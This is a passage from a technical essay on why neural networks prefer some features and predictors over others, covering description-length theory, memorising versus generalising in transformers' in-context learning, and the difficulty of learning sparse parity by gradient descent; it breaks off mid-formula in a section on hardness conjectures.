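The following example combines the colour reliability of scenario A with the label noise of scenario B. The model costs are invented.

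| Model | Bits for the model | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 7,500 examples | Total, 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 0.81 | 860 | 6,125 | 16,250 |
| Shape | 1,050 | 0.61 | 1,660 | 5,625 | 13,250 |
| Colour and watermark | 7,150 | 0 | 7,150 | 7,150 | 7,150 |

The shape model overtakes the colour model at 1,000/0.20 = 5,000 examples, and the watermark model overtakes the shape model at 6,100/0.61 = 10,000. Past 10,000 examples, the network has the best in-distribution accuracy the data allow, but it can fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns. A network trained on 7,500 examples would still get about 85% right in that environment.

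Marty and colleagues saw part of this in scenario B, where reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then gave way to reliance on the watermark. They suggest that limiting the training data can protect robustness, but this requires knowing roughly where the window lies, and it reduces in-distribution accuracy. More varied environments could instead move the window's lower edge, because they make colour a worse predictor, so the switch to shape happens with less data.

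### Measuring the length of a network

The formula for $N^*$ uses the number of bits needed to encode each model, and for neural networks that number depends heavily on the code. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes on the 60,000 training labels of MNIST. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. Writing out a network's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million bits. The best code in the paper sends the labels and, implicitly, the network in 4,100 bits.

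That code is called prequential, short for predictive sequential, and works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples and every detail of training.
2. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model.
3. Both train identical networks on the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next block of labels with that network's predictions, so well-predicted labels take few bits.
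5. The receiver decodes the block, and both return to step 3 until no labels remain.

The receiver can now train the same final network as the sender, although nobody ever sent a weight. Marty and colleagues estimate the network's share of the message by subtracting what the labels would have cost with the final network from the start:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

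Here $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$th. On a plot of loss against dataset size, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A network that needs few examples to reach its final loss counts as simple.

To find the cost of a single feature, they shuffled all the others in the training data, so that the network could learn only that one. Suppose the measurements came out like this:

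| Block | Examples in block | Bits per label, colour only | Bits per label, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Third | 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Later | | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The colour model takes 100 × 0.40 = 40 bits. The shape model takes 100 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.45 + 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,540 bits. Dividing the difference of 2,500 bits by the saving of 0.25 bits per label again gives a switching point of 10,000 labels.

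But a partly trained shape network is also a candidate. After 1,100 examples it costs only 320 bits and needs 0.30 bits per label, so it overtakes colour at 280/0.05 = 5,600 examples. Marty and colleagues include such intermediate networks in their calculation, and this simplifies the prediction. If $\ell(n)$ is the loss after training on $n$ examples of one feature, the best stopping point $t$ for a dataset of size $N$ solves

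$$\min_t\left[\int_0^t\big(\ell(n)-\ell(t)\big)\,dn+N\ell(t)\right]=\int_0^N\ell(n)\,dn$$

The derivative with respect to $t$ is $(N-t)\,\ell'(t)$, so the minimum is at $t=N$ as long as the loss keeps falling. The formula also assumes that the loss is the same on the shuffled and the original data. In the table, both running totals reach 2,000 bits at 5,600 examples. The theory therefore predicts that a network will use whichever feature has the smaller accumulated loss when the same kind of network learns it alone.

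### How much of the agreement is a prediction

Here, a rule is "simple" if the learner in question can learn it from few examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used the same code explicitly to measure a learner's inductive bias. They trained networks on nine-symbol strings whose answer was the middle symbol, which is also the fifth. They then measured how many bits the code needed for further examples, of other lengths, that followed one rule or the other. With a convolutional network, it needed 0 bits for the "fifth symbol" rule and about 292 for the "middle symbol" rule. With a transformer, it needed about 51 and 7 bits. The "fifth symbol" rule was therefore simpler for the convolutional network, and the "middle symbol" rule was simpler for the transformer.

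The length of a prequential message should also include the learning algorithm, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out. The algorithm's length is the same for every feature that one learner considers, so it cancels out of $N^*$. It doesn't cancel when comparing learners, because a learner with a built-in rule needs almost no additional bits to encode that rule. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the learning algorithm can contain prior knowledge, and suggest that pretraining reduces the bits needed for complex features in this way.

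Their result is still a real prediction in one respect, because they measured each feature's learning curve separately, and the definition of $L$ does not guarantee that those curves will predict the outcome when the features compete. Gradient starvation or memorisation could have kept the networks relying on colour long after the predicted switch, but neither did.

Similar measurements had already worked on language. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanied the correct one. The easier the correct feature was to learn relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed before they used the correct one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Lovering and colleagues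 caution that they did not establish causation.

The correlation of 0.976 is weaker evidence for compression in particular. Suppose a network simply used whichever feature would give the lower loss at the current dataset size. In the table above, it would switch after 1,100 examples instead of 5,600. Now suppose that the loss from shape alone falls as $cn^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, while the loss from colour is a constant $h$. The two rules then give

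$$N_{\text{current}}=\left(\frac{c}{h}\right)^{1/a},\qquad N_{\text{total}}=(1-a)^{-1/a}\,N_{\text{current}}$$

With $a=\tfrac12$, the second is always four times the first. Multiplying by a constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so both rules would correlate equally well with the observations. Only the distance from the line of equality could distinguish them. Marty and colleagues report no comparison with a rule of this kind.

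A second alternative, which doesn't use description length, comes from a linear model with one core and one misleading feature. For this model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) predicts simplicity bias when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the sizes of the misleading and core features and $\alpha$ is how often the misleading feature matches the label. At $\alpha=0.9$, the misleading feature must be more than 1.25 times as large as the core one. The condition doesn't include dataset size, so it can't by itself explain why the networks switched as the coloured-digit datasets grew.

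It is also unclear whether the excess loss measures a description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the split between model bits and data bits as heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the split a firmer basis by proving that the excess is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights. The proof needs a condition that fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights nearly identify the labels. The theorem also measures description length against the range of weights that the same training algorithm produces, so the result still depends on the learner.

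An upper bound can be very loose. In a synthetic test with 200,000 yes-or-no labels, Lovering and colleagues measured a code length of about 398,000 bits for their hardest feature, although sending the labels without a model would have taken only 200,000. Networks trained on the early blocks had overfitted and predicted later labels worse than a coin flip.

### A measure that does not use the learner

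A measure of simplicity independent of the learner would need a code fixed before any training. Such a code can't give every predictor a short description, because at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* offers one definition, based on the length of the best program that runs within a time limit. We could show that networks learn the predictors an ideal compressor would select only if the measure predicted the switching points of several architectures without using their learning curves.

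Rough calculations suggest that this would be difficult. A program could identify the environment in scenario B by storing a list of 50 watermark patterns, which takes 50 × 32 = 1,600 bits, plus a little for the rest of the rule. If 1,600 bits replaces the 7,150 in the earlier example, the watermark model overtakes colour at about 1,900 examples, and shape never gives the shortest total. Yet the real networks in scenario B did rely on shape at intermediate sizes. Unless a useful shape rule is extremely short, they did so because networks are slow to learn lists of arbitrary patterns, not because the lists are long.

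The noisy slab data of Shah and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Using a slab would save about 0.1 bits per example, which would offset its 160 extra bits after 1,600 examples, but the networks still used the linear feature at 40,000. The theory could accommodate this result by using prequential code length. If a network trained on the slabs alone would accumulate more than 4,000 bits of excess loss, the theory predicts no switch by 40,000 examples.

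Rescaling a feature is an even simpler test. A program could undo the 64-fold scaling that led Hermann and colleagues' ReLU networks to over-rely on a shortcut with about six extra bits. Under a learner-independent code, the original and rescaled features would be almost equally simple, so the code would not capture this effect. A prequential cost could reflect it because the larger feature is faster to learn.

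The coloured-digit results therefore support the claim that the networks used roughly the features an ideal compressor would use if each feature required as many bits as the network's own learning curve implies. Whether this makes their use of features optimal depends on whether the learner's own biases may count as part of the bound.

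## Transformers learning from context, where the optimal predictor is known

Marty and colleagues had to estimate the best predictor of the coloured-digit labels by training more networks, because there was no formula for it. Some simpler prediction tasks have such a formula, so researchers can compare a trained network's answers with the best possible ones at every step.

The networks in these games are transformers, which take a sequence and predict its next element. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position collects information from earlier positions, and usually a small feedforward network that processes the result. The prediction can therefore depend on examples earlier in the sequence, and the ability to use them without any change to the weights is called in-context learning. For instance, a language model given three English words with their French translations can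 often translate a fourth.

### Guessing the next ball

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, train transformers to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns. Before training, they create $D$ urns at random, with every mix of $m$ colours equally likely. For each training sequence, they pick one of these urns and draw balls from it, putting each ball back. The network is given the colours drawn so far, but not which urn they came from, and predicts the next colour.

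A predictor that knows the $D$ urns can weight each one by how well it explains the balls so far. This is the memorising predictor:

$$M(k\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d^{(k)}\,L_d(s)}{\sum_{d=1}^{D}L_d(s)},\qquad L_d(s)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}$$

Here $w_d^{(k)}$ is the share of colour $k$ in urn $d$, and $n_j$ is the number of balls of colour $j$ in the sequence $s$. It memorises urns, not sequences. The generalising predictor knows only that the urn came from the wide distribution. After $n$ balls, it gives colour $k$ the probability

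$$G(k\mid s)=\frac{n_k+1}{n+m}$$

Both are Bayes-optimal, but for different sources of sequences: $M$ for the training urns and $G$ for all possible urns. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 60% red balls and the other with 10%, and the rest are blue. The two rules then give these probabilities that the next ball is red:

| Balls seen | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 50% |
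| 2 red | 59% | 75% |
| 12 red, 8 blue | 60% | 59% |
| 18 red, 2 blue | 60% | 86% |

After two red balls, the memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 60% urn, while the generalising predictor's estimate moves too far toward red. After twenty balls from that urn, their predictions nearly match. The draws in the last row would be very unusual for either training urn. If they came from a new urn, the generalising predictor's estimate is far closer to the truth.

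Every training sequence is new, so training loss and in-distribution loss are practically the same. The memorising predictor minimises both, and the generalising predictor is best under a shift to new urns. The difference between the two predictors shrinks as $D$ grows, because a thousand random urns cover the possible mixes much better than two.

### The same choice in linear regression

In the regression version, a task is a list of weights $w$ instead of an urn. The network sees pairs of an input $x$ and an answer $y=w^{\top}x+\text{noise}$, then has to predict the answer for a new $x$. The two predictors estimate $w$ as

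$$\hat w_M=\frac{\sum_d e^{-E_d/2\sigma^2}\,w_d}{\sum_d e^{-E_d/2\sigma^2}},\qquad \hat w_G=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where $E_d$ is the sum of squared errors that task $d$ makes on the pairs so far, $X$ and $y$ collect those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalising rule is ridge regression, which fits the pairs but pulls the weights towards zero. It is optimal when the tasks come from a bell curve around zero. With a single weight, noise variance 0.25 and one pair $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge regression estimates the weight at 0.80. If the training tasks had weights 0.5 and −1, the memorising predictor estimates it at 0.50.

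In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on this game with eight weights per task and up to 16 pairs per sequence. With up to about 64 tasks, their main network performed like the memorising predictor. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of extra training reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below the threshold, but closer to ridge regression above it, even on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the network handled new tasks almost optimally, but its training loss was higher than the memorising predictor's. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the tasks in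 the training data.

When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold did not move, which suggests that the networks did not simply need more training. The main network may also have had enough space to store the tasks, since it has about 1.6 million weights by the usual count for its design and 32,768 tasks amount to about 262,000 numbers, though finding the right task in a single pass is a separate problem. It did better on new tasks than a memorising predictor with optimally blurred memories of the tasks, so it was not just storing them imprecisely. Capacity did matter in the smaller network, where adding or widening layers raised the threshold. In the main network, weight decay lowered the threshold.

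Below the threshold, networks often approached ridge regression early in training and then shifted to the memorising predictor, a pattern called transient generalisation. Any explanation has to cover why a network first learns the rule with the higher training loss, and why it later shifts away from that rule when trained on some numbers of tasks but apparently not on others.

### A trade-off between fit and program length

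Taking a resource-rational approach, Wurgaft and colleagues propose that a network behaves roughly like an ideal Bayesian reasoner weighing the two predictors against each other. The reasoner starts with a preference for simple predictors:

$$p(Q)\propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$$

where $K(Q)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes predictor $Q$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly length counts. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's code and data with four standard tools and take the smallest result. The memorising predictor has to include a table of all the training tasks, so its length grows with $D$. The generalising predictor's does not.

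The evidence from training pulls the other way. On average, each sequence favours the memorising predictor by $\Delta L$, the difference between the two predictors' losses. An ideal reasoner would add up this advantage in full over $N$ training steps. But a network's loss typically falls as a power of $N$, like $A/N^{\alpha}$, and Wurgaft and colleagues therefore assume that its evidence grows only as $N^{1-\alpha}$. The log-odds in favour of memorising are then

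$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta},\qquad \Delta K^{\beta}=\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much each unit of evidence counts. The predicted output is an average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising and the rest on generalising. They have equal weight when $\eta=0$, which gives the time of switching:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

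For example, let $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$, $\Delta L=0.02$ and $\Delta K^{\beta}=4$. The weight on memorising is 12% after 10,000 steps, 50% after 40,000 and 88% after 90,000. If doubling the number of tasks halves $\Delta L$ to 0.01 and raises $\Delta K^{\beta}$ to 6, the switch to memorising, where the weight reaches 50%, comes at 360,000 steps instead of 40,000. With enough tasks, the switch can come so late that the network seems to generalise permanently.

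For each combination of network width, sequence length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's outputs. One fit covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, at many points in training. The researchers used 80% of these conditions for fitting and the rest for checking. They also measured where each network's answers lay on a scale from the generalising predictor to the memorising one, and compared this position with the predicted weight. Besides urns and regression, they tested a classification game in which the network labels an item that appeared earlier in the sequence.

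| Game | Average match with the network's outputs | Correlation of predicted weight with measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the stronger evidence. With many tasks, the two predictors make similar predictions, so almost any average of them would match the outputs well. The position is harder to match, and the theory predicted it without a separate fit.

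The theory also predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks. Most of the switches observed in the urn game fit this prediction, but the last two came later than predicted. Raventós and colleagues measured a different time, when a network is closest to ridge regression, and found that it grew more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of tasks.

### What the three fitted numbers absorb

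Program length, unlike the code lengths in the coloured-digit study, doesn't depend on the network's own learning curve. The exponent $\beta$ brings back some dependence on the network, because its value can be determined only from the network's behaviour. Suppose the memorising program is 10,000 bits long and the other is 2,000. The starting odds against memorising are $2^{8000}$ to 1 with $\beta=1$, the standard choice in the theory of program length, but only about 3.3 to 1 with $\beta=0.2$. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed $\beta$, the preference for simplicity became much too strong to match the networks. The networks' bias towards simplicity is therefore far weaker than program length alone implies.

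The fitted $\beta$ also falls roughly exponentially as the feedforward layers get wider, and wider networks memorise more. The programs stay the same length, so width presumably changes how easily the network can implement them, and $\beta$ therefore describes the architecture as well as the predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple link between a predictor's program length and how hard it is for a transformer to implement a crucial limitation. The link failed in three of the classification conditions, where they had to multiply the length of the generalising program by five to get a good fit.

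The exponent $\alpha$ also covers another departure from the ideal. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives how fast a Bayesian learner learns the contents of its training topics in a related model of documents. The learner's excess loss is about half the number of parameters that describe the topics, divided by the number of training tokens. This formula can be roughly applied to the urns. 256 urns with eight colours have 2,048 parameters, and the networks saw 8,192 balls per step, so the excess loss after 1,000 steps would be about 0.0001 per ball. Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps to observe the switch at 256 urns. Not knowing the urns' contents can explain a brief generalising phase even in an ideal learner, but probably not one that long.

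Networks trained with a constant step size often stopped partway between the two predictors, although the theory predicts that they eventually memorise fully. Gradually shrinking the step size brought some runs closer to the predicted course, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the step size was raised to its full value over the first 500 training steps, but not when this took 5,000.

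### Complexity measured in the weights

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains the same transition with a complexity measure taken from the network itself, the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is low if many small changes to the trained weights barely raise the loss. It can be thought of as the number of weights that effectively have to be set precisely.

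For a Bayesian learner choosing between regions of weights after $n$ examples, the log-odds in favour of memorising are approximately

$$n(\ell_G-\ell_M)-(\lambda_M-\lambda_G)\ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of each solution and $\lambda$ its coefficient. The loss advantage grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity penalty only as $\ln n$. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the coefficient by 100, the learner prefers generalising until about 117,000 examples and memorising after that.

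Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on regression with different numbers of tasks. Fully trained networks behaved like the memorising predictor when trained on up to 128 tasks and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between. The measured coefficient of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the ridge networks around the point where transient generalisation began, as the theory requires. It then levelled off above 32 tasks, which the theory did not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have approximated the memorising predictor incompletely.

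Carroll and colleagues calculate their measure from the trained weights, so it reflects the architecture without a fitted exponent. For the same reason, they could not calculate it for a predictor that no network had learned. They also give no numerical forecast of when a network will switch, and they derived their formula for Bayesian inference over weights, not for gradient training. The formula implies that the memorising solution is always favoured eventually, but networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression, and the paper leaves this discrepancy unexplained.

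### A race between two circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) gives an explanation that does not require a preference for simplicity. In its game, each sequence contains 100 items, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by one of those items without its label. The network can use attention to copy the label from the sequence, or use its feedforward part to recall the label from its weights. Both methods can answer every training question correctly, so neither has the clear loss advantage that memorising has in the urn game. The network learned to recall when there were fewer than about 10,000 different items, and to copy when there were more.

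In their simplified model, the two parts add their scores, and each learns from whatever error remains. If recall removes the error first, the copying circuit gets too little gradient to form, much as a fast feature starves a slow one. Copying wins if

$$t_{\text{copy}}<I,\qquad I=2\int_0^{\infty}c(t)\,dt$$

where $t_{\text{copy}}$ is the time copying needs when nothing competes with it, and $c(t)$ is the average probability that the recalling part still gives to the wrong label. $I$ can be read as the time needed to memorise all the items. If the network lacks the capacity to memorise them, $c$ never falls to zero, $I$ is infinite and copying always wins eventually. If $I$ is finite, the outcome depends on which circuit is faster.

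Nguyen and Reddy trained the feedforward part alone on 500 to 50,000 items and found that $I$ was finite throughout and grew as about the 0.7 power of the number of items. The time to learn copying should grow in proportion to the sequence length. Setting the two times equal predicts that the threshold grows as the length to the power $1/0.7\approx1.43$, and the exponent for the full transformer was 1.41. This is a demanding test because they obtained the 0.7 without using the transformer's threshold.

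The copying circuit also faded later in training, but only when Nguyen and Reddy penalised large weights more heavily in the attention part than in the feedforward part. In the urn game, networks stopped using the generalising rule without any such penalty. This difference would make sense if the urn networks switched because doing so lowered their loss, since recall gives no lower loss than copying here.

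### Changing the speed but not the solutions

These explanations predict many of the same changes as the number of tasks grows, so good fits to the same curves cannot decide between them. An experiment that changes how fast a circuit learns, without changing the available solutions, can better distinguish them. The predictors' losses, their program lengths, and the loss around each setting of the weights all stay the same. If the threshold still moves, learning speed has an effect that neither complexity measure captures.

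In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran this experiment on sequences built from ten possible states, where the next state depends only on the current one. Each set of rules for moving between states, called a Markov chain, corresponds to an urn. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts from what followed them. The memorising circuit condenses the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this summary with one from another sequence, the network predicted according to that other sequence's chain.

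Two-layer transformers trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorising, while those trained on more learned to generalise first. This threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues shrank the weight updates that build the generalising circuit, without changing what the network computes with any given weights. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation could fit this result if its three parameters were re-estimated, but the parameters would then describe the training method as well as the predictors. In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues supplied the identity of the chain, and the threshold rose tenfold. This result is less decisive, because supplying the identity makes the memorising program shorter as well as faster to learn.

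Nguyen and Reddy found a similar result by changing the data. In ordinary sequences, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the one that appears more often, because the item being asked about is among those in the sequence. This clue pushes the attention weights towards copying early in training. When every sequence contained equal numbers of the two labels, the clue disappeared and many more networks failed to learn copying, even though copying was still as accurate as before and did not need a longer program.

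The variation between repeated runs also favours a race near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Each network either learned to generalise early or had not done so after 50,000 steps. An equation that sets one weight for each number of tasks predicts the same blend of the two predictors in every run. This objection to the equation may apply only where the generalising circuit forms abruptly. In regression, Carroll and colleagues found networks that ended between the two predictors, and the urn game does not need the look-back circuit.

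Capacity seems to matter at a higher threshold, about 7,000 chains. Between about 94 chains and that threshold, Gibson and colleagues' networks generalised first and memorised later. The delay before memorising grew as $(7000-K)^{-2}$ for $K$ chains, which makes it nine times as long at 6,000 chains as at 4,000. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely because it cannot retrieve so many chains reliably. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the summary into a prediction lowered this limit by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that builds the summary hardly changed it.

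This could answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open, but the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from finite runs. On Wurgaft and colleagues' theory, memorisation would only take longer and longer. To distinguish a real limit from slow memorisation, researchers could start training above the proposed limit from weights constructed to memorise the chains. If nobody can construct such weights for the architecture, the limit is due to capacity, and the memorising predictor is outside the model class. If the weights exist and training stays near them, the network trained from an ordinary initialisation failed to reach a better predictor in its class.

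Another possibility is that memorising depends on details of the task collection that are slow to learn, as high-frequency sine waves are. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies kernel regression, which learns how to weight a fixed set of features. Kernel regression learns the low-order statistics of the tasks, such as their average and spread, before the higher-order ones. In a large set of tasks, the low-order statistics are nearly the same as in the distribution the tasks came from, so a learner that knows only these would tend to generalise. The paper suggests that networks that also learn their features may learn the statistics in the same order.

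### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues disagree partly because they use different priors. A network that follows ridge regression is close to optimal under a prior that covers every task in the wider distribution. It is not Bayes-optimal under a prior that contains only the training tasks, and more training above the threshold does not appear to change that. Wurgaft and colleagues add a prior over the predictors themselves. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given that prior and the slow growth of evidence.

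They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' observation that more training above the threshold moves networks only towards ridge regression. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, and approached the memorising predictor faster. They expect such networks to memorise eventually. But these networks were smaller and saw far fewer tasks than the 16,384 or more at which Raventós and colleagues placed their main threshold, so the result does not settle what happens above that threshold.

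Other work finds close agreement with a Bayesian predictor when the prior is known. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares a transformer with the exact Bayesian answer for a mixture of several families of functions. The gap was below 0.01 on 1,000 test sequences, and it generally shrank with more training sequences and longer contexts. However, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which capable transformers stayed close to the Bayesian answer within the families they had trained on but not outside them. It therefore treats the Bayesian predictor as a standard for testing networks rather than assuming that they match it.

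Wurgaft and colleagues' prior is harder to use as such a standard, because they fitted its strength to the networks they were explaining. Their equation still held on the conditions they had set aside for testing, so the trade-off between fit and complexity describes these networks well, whether or not the fitted prior can count as part of the bound.

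## Parity: a function that is easy to represent and hard to find by gradient

In the urn and regression games, a network could improve gradually towards either of two good predictors, but in the parity problem a partial solution is no better than guessing. An input is a list of $n$ random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in $k$ hidden positions is odd. The other $n-k$ bits don't affect the label. Suppose $n=30$ and the hidden positions are 4, 11 and 23. A learner that has found positions 4 and 11 but not 23 still predicts the label no better than a coin flip. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, researchers call the problem sparse parity.

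### Three units are enough

Let $c$ be the number of ones in the hidden positions. For $k=3$, a network with three ReLU units can compute

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(c)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-2)$$

which equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $c=0$, 1, 2 and 3. Each unit has a weight of 1 on the hidden positions and 0 on all others, and the units differ only in their added constants. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that $k$ such units are the minimum, and that a single unit is enough if its fixed function is a sine wave. The best network in the class therefore makes no errors, either on the training data or on new data that follow the same rule. The rule is also short, since naming 3 positions out of 30 takes about 12 bits.

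Finding the rule takes little data if the labels are correct. Let $h_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is hidden and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one equation,

$$x_1h_1+x_2h_2+\dots+x_nh_n=y\pmod 2$$

Suppose $n=3$ and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $h_3=1$. The second then gives $h_2=0$, and the first gives $h_1=1$. Gaussian elimination solves such equations systematically and needs only slightly more than $n$ random examples. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), the running time of Gaussian elimination on $m$ examples grows as $mn^2$, which is 36,000 for 40 examples of 30 bits.

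Wrong labels ruin this method because elimination adds equations together, which also adds their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sum of 15 equations is wrong 48% of the time.

### Why gradients carry almost no signal

The argument is easier with bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, where $-1$ stands for a one. The label is then the product of the hidden bits, $y=\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, where $S$ is the hidden subset. For any other subset $T$,

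$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)\big]=0$$

The product of two different parities depends only on the bits that are in one subset but not the other. Flipping any one of these bits reverses the product's sign, so it averages to zero over uniformly random inputs. For a parity of three bits, a guess with two of the bits right therefore has zero correlation with the label, the same as a guess with none right.

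Training adjusts each weight using the average of $y\,g(x)$ over the examples, where $g$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. (With squared loss, the gradient has another term, but that term doesn't involve the labels.) Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, so we can write $g=\sum_T a_T\chi_T$. All the terms except the one for $S$ average to zero, which leaves

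$$\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]=a_S$$

The squares of all the coefficients $a_T$ add up to the average of $g^2$. If that average is 1, the squared coefficients for the $\binom nk$ possible hidden subsets of size $k$ add up to at most 1, so for a randomly chosen hidden subset $S$ the expected value of $a_S^2$ is at most $1/\binom nk$.

| Bits | Hidden positions | Possible subsets | Typical size of the signal, at most |
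|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | 0.016 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,405 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.00000009 |

The average over a batch of $B$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt B$, so reducing this error to the size of the signal takes about as many examples as there are possible subsets. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, generalise this calculation using cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. For sparse parity, it is about $1/\binom nk$.

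A target with easier parts would not have this problem. In $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, the first term correlates with a single bit, and once a network has learned it, the next term is easier to find. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews work that attributes parity's difficulty to the lack of such a staircase of terms.

### What the statistical-query bound covers

Kearns turned this kind of argument into a general limit in 1998. A statistical-query learner can ask for the average of any bounded function of the input and label, correct to within a tolerance $\tau$, but it never sees individual examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can test for only about $1/\tau^2$ parities, or about 100 when the tolerance is 0.1. If the hidden subset contains 5 of 100 positions, there are about 75 million possibilities, so the learner needs roughly 750,000 queries.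 In general, the number of queries grows as $n^k$ for a fixed tolerance. When the hidden subset can have any size, the learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

The bound covers gradient descent on any architecture when each gradient is an average known only approximately. Each weight's derivative counts as a query, so training a network with many weights requires many queries per step. The bound does not cover Gaussian elimination, because that method uses exact individual examples. Strictly speaking, it does not cover SGD with very small batches either.

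Abbe and Sandon prove a similar limit directly for training with averaged gradients. They consider networks of polynomial size, meaning that the number of weights grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, with any starting weights and random noise added to every update. For large enough $n$, training for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps cannot raise the accuracy on a random parity above $\tfrac12+2^{-n/10}$. The noise can be exponentially small. If the same amount were added to the labels instead, rounding would remove it and Gaussian elimination would still work. Training fails because averaging cancels nearly all the information about the subset in the individual examples.

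### Hardness claims after October 2026

Both of these limits are proved without unproved assumptions, but they apply only to certain learners. The claim that noisy sparse parity is hard for every algorithm is a conjecture. Barak and colleagues trace it to Alekhnovich in 2003 and describe the common belief that the problem takes $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, meaning at least $n^{ck}$ for some constant $c > 0$, even when very few labels are wrong.

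Several well-known hardness conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each, can all hold at once. The hypothesis said that this takes time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in time

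$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

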